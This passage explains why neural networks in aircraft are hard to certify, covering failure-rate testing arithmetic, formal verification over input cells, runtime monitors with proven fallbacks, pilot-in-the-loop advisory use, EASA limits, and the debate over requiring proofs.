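For large aircraft, authorities generally expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low in any practical amount of time.

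If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours of testing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the engineers need enough failure-free hours to make this probability 5% or less. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹, T is about 3 billion hours. A single failure during the test raises the total to about 4.7 billion.

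| Level | Usual limit on failures per hour | Failure-free test hours needed | Time with one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (minor) | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days |
| C (major) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| B (hazardous) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| A (catastrophic) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the earlier hours were flown with a different function.

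Simulation is much faster than flight testing. If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times real time, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But this measures the failure rate of the simulated aircraft, which may differ from that of the real one. The racing car's simulator, for example, did not model reflected laser rays, so even a billion hours of simulation would not have included one.

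A system that acts only rarely needs fewer test encounters. If a collision avoidance system has to act once in every 1,000 flight hours, it can fail in one encounter per million and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so 3 million encounters without a failure would be enough. Engineers would still need a representative sample of encounters, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

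Ordinary flight software can't pass such a test either, and authorities don't require it to. They rely on traceability, reviews and coverage to show that the developers have found the serious errors. Most of that evidence is unavailable for a neural network. Testing can't replace the missing evidence at level A or B, but it can at level D, and perhaps at level C with a large fleet.

### What an applicant can do instead

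If a verifier proves a property up to 30,000 feet and times out above that, the applicant can shrink the operational domain and ask for approval only up to 30,000 feet. This works well for limits that an instrument can measure, but less well for a limit such as "runways that look like those in the training data". Cofer's list of tools includes detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these detectors also make mistakes, so the applicant needs evidence of how often.

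Cofer proposes allowing a network even at level A if it is simple, with only a few numerical inputs that each have a known minimum and maximum. Clavière, also of Collins Aerospace, describes a method for networks that approximate a function over such a range of inputs. The method divides the range into cells and uses formal verification to put an upper limit on the error in each.

For example, a network might approximate x². In the cell from x = 0.5 to 0.6, the true value lies between 0.25 and 0.36. If the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 0.24 and 0.37, the error there can't exceed 0.12. Smaller cells give a tighter limit. With 100 divisions per input, two inputs need 10,000 cells and five need 10 billion, so this approach suits only very small problems unless the cells can be larger where the function changes slowly.

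Another option is to round every input to a value in the training data before the network receives it. The network then has a finite list of possible inputs, and engineers can test all of them.

These methods need a reference function to compare the network with, and where one exists, the aircraft could often run the original algorithm instead. The networks that are easiest to certify therefore tend to be the least needed. Cofer acknowledges that the simplest applications do not need machine learning and use it only to save memory or computing time.

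Engineers can add a runtime monitor with a proven fallback. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A monitor predicts where each route will lead and where the other aircraft will go, checks the separation, and selects the backup's route if the network's is unsafe. One test scenario used a deliberately defective network. The monitor and the backup are ordinary software, so engineers can trace their requirements, measure coverage and prove properties of them without analysing the network.

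The same talk gives an example of what such a monitor could catch. Cofer and two co-workers used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

A monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second, and the fallback turns one of them at 3 degrees per second, that aircraft needs about 4.4 seconds to move 500 feet sideways. In that time the two close more than 8,000 feet. A monitor that waited until they were 2,000 feet apart would detect the danger correctly, but too late to prevent a collision. The proof therefore has to show that the fallback is safe from every state in which a switch can happen, and it depends on the sensors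 and the flight model as much as any other closed-loop proof does.

Without a proof, engineers have to measure how often the monitor misses a dangerous output. If the network fails once in a million hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing the network then takes 3 million hours instead of 3 billion. But showing that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 network failures, all caught, and a good network produces very few. Engineers can insert artificial failures, though these may be easier to catch than real ones.

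*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that examined runtime monitoring, finds that certification methods still need significant advances.

One option is to give the network a less critical role, as Collins Aerospace did with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions and training data, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on an issue paper that sets out how such a network can meet the requirements. This is one of the few concrete precedents, and the evidence Collins first submitted did not include a formal proof.

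A pilot in the loop lowers the level only if the pilot can notice a bad recommendation and has time to reject it. EASA warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. A pilot has minutes to consider advice on cruising altitude but only seconds to act on a warning to turn immediately, and a pilot who stops to check the warning may respond too late for it to help.

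Regulators can refuse to approve a network. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA excludes networks from level A and B components for now, and accepts only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. EASA also gives no credit for placing a network inside a larger system, so the network must still meet the full requirements of its assigned level. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA will revisit these limits as methods improve.

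### Should authorities demand a proof?

The argument for requiring proof at levels A and B starts from the testing table, which shows that no practical test can establish that a network is safe enough. Networks also lack the traceability that supports ordinary software. Rare errors are more serious because every aircraft in a fleet runs the same weights. A network that causes one accident per million hours has about a 5% chance of completing 3 million test hours without a failure. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, it would then cause about three accidents a year.

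The electricity grid and ACAS Xu cases support this argument, because in both, a search over the whole domain exposed dangers that more limited checks had missed.

The argument against requiring proof is that it would exclude the systems that could do the most good. Bezzecchi and colleagues, two of whom work for helicopter manufacturers, want neural networks to help crews find casualties and detect unexpected obstacles. These tasks depend on cameras and other sensors, and nobody can write a formula for what counts as a casualty or an obstacle in the sensor data. EASA also accepts that some uses of AI could reduce risks that conventional methods can't.

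An obstacle warning can be worthwhile without reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. If it detects 95% of the obstacles that a crew would otherwise hit, and the crew responds every time, it prevents 19 out of 20 such accidents. But crews who rely on the warning may fly in weather they would once have avoided. If that put them on course to hit 20 times as many obstacles, there would be as many accidents as before. Only evidence from operation, not a proof about the network, could show how much crews change their behaviour.

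A requirement for proof could also encourage applicants to prove whatever is easiest. The bearing network could pass its stability and monotonicity checks and still be wrong about every bearing. The racing car's controllers were proved to have the right property, but the scanner model was wrong and the car crashed. An authority that accepted such proofs as sufficient would make certification slower and more expensive without making flight safer.

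This objection is strong against requiring a proof about the network, but weaker against requiring a proof that the function is safe. A level A function can include an unproved network if a proven monitor and fallback keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does. That rule would allow many advisory and planning systems and still protect against rare network errors. It would not help with a landing that relies on a camera alone, because a monitor would have no independent measurement of the runway to compare with the network's estimate. Refusing certification is the better decision until such an aircraft carries a second sensor.
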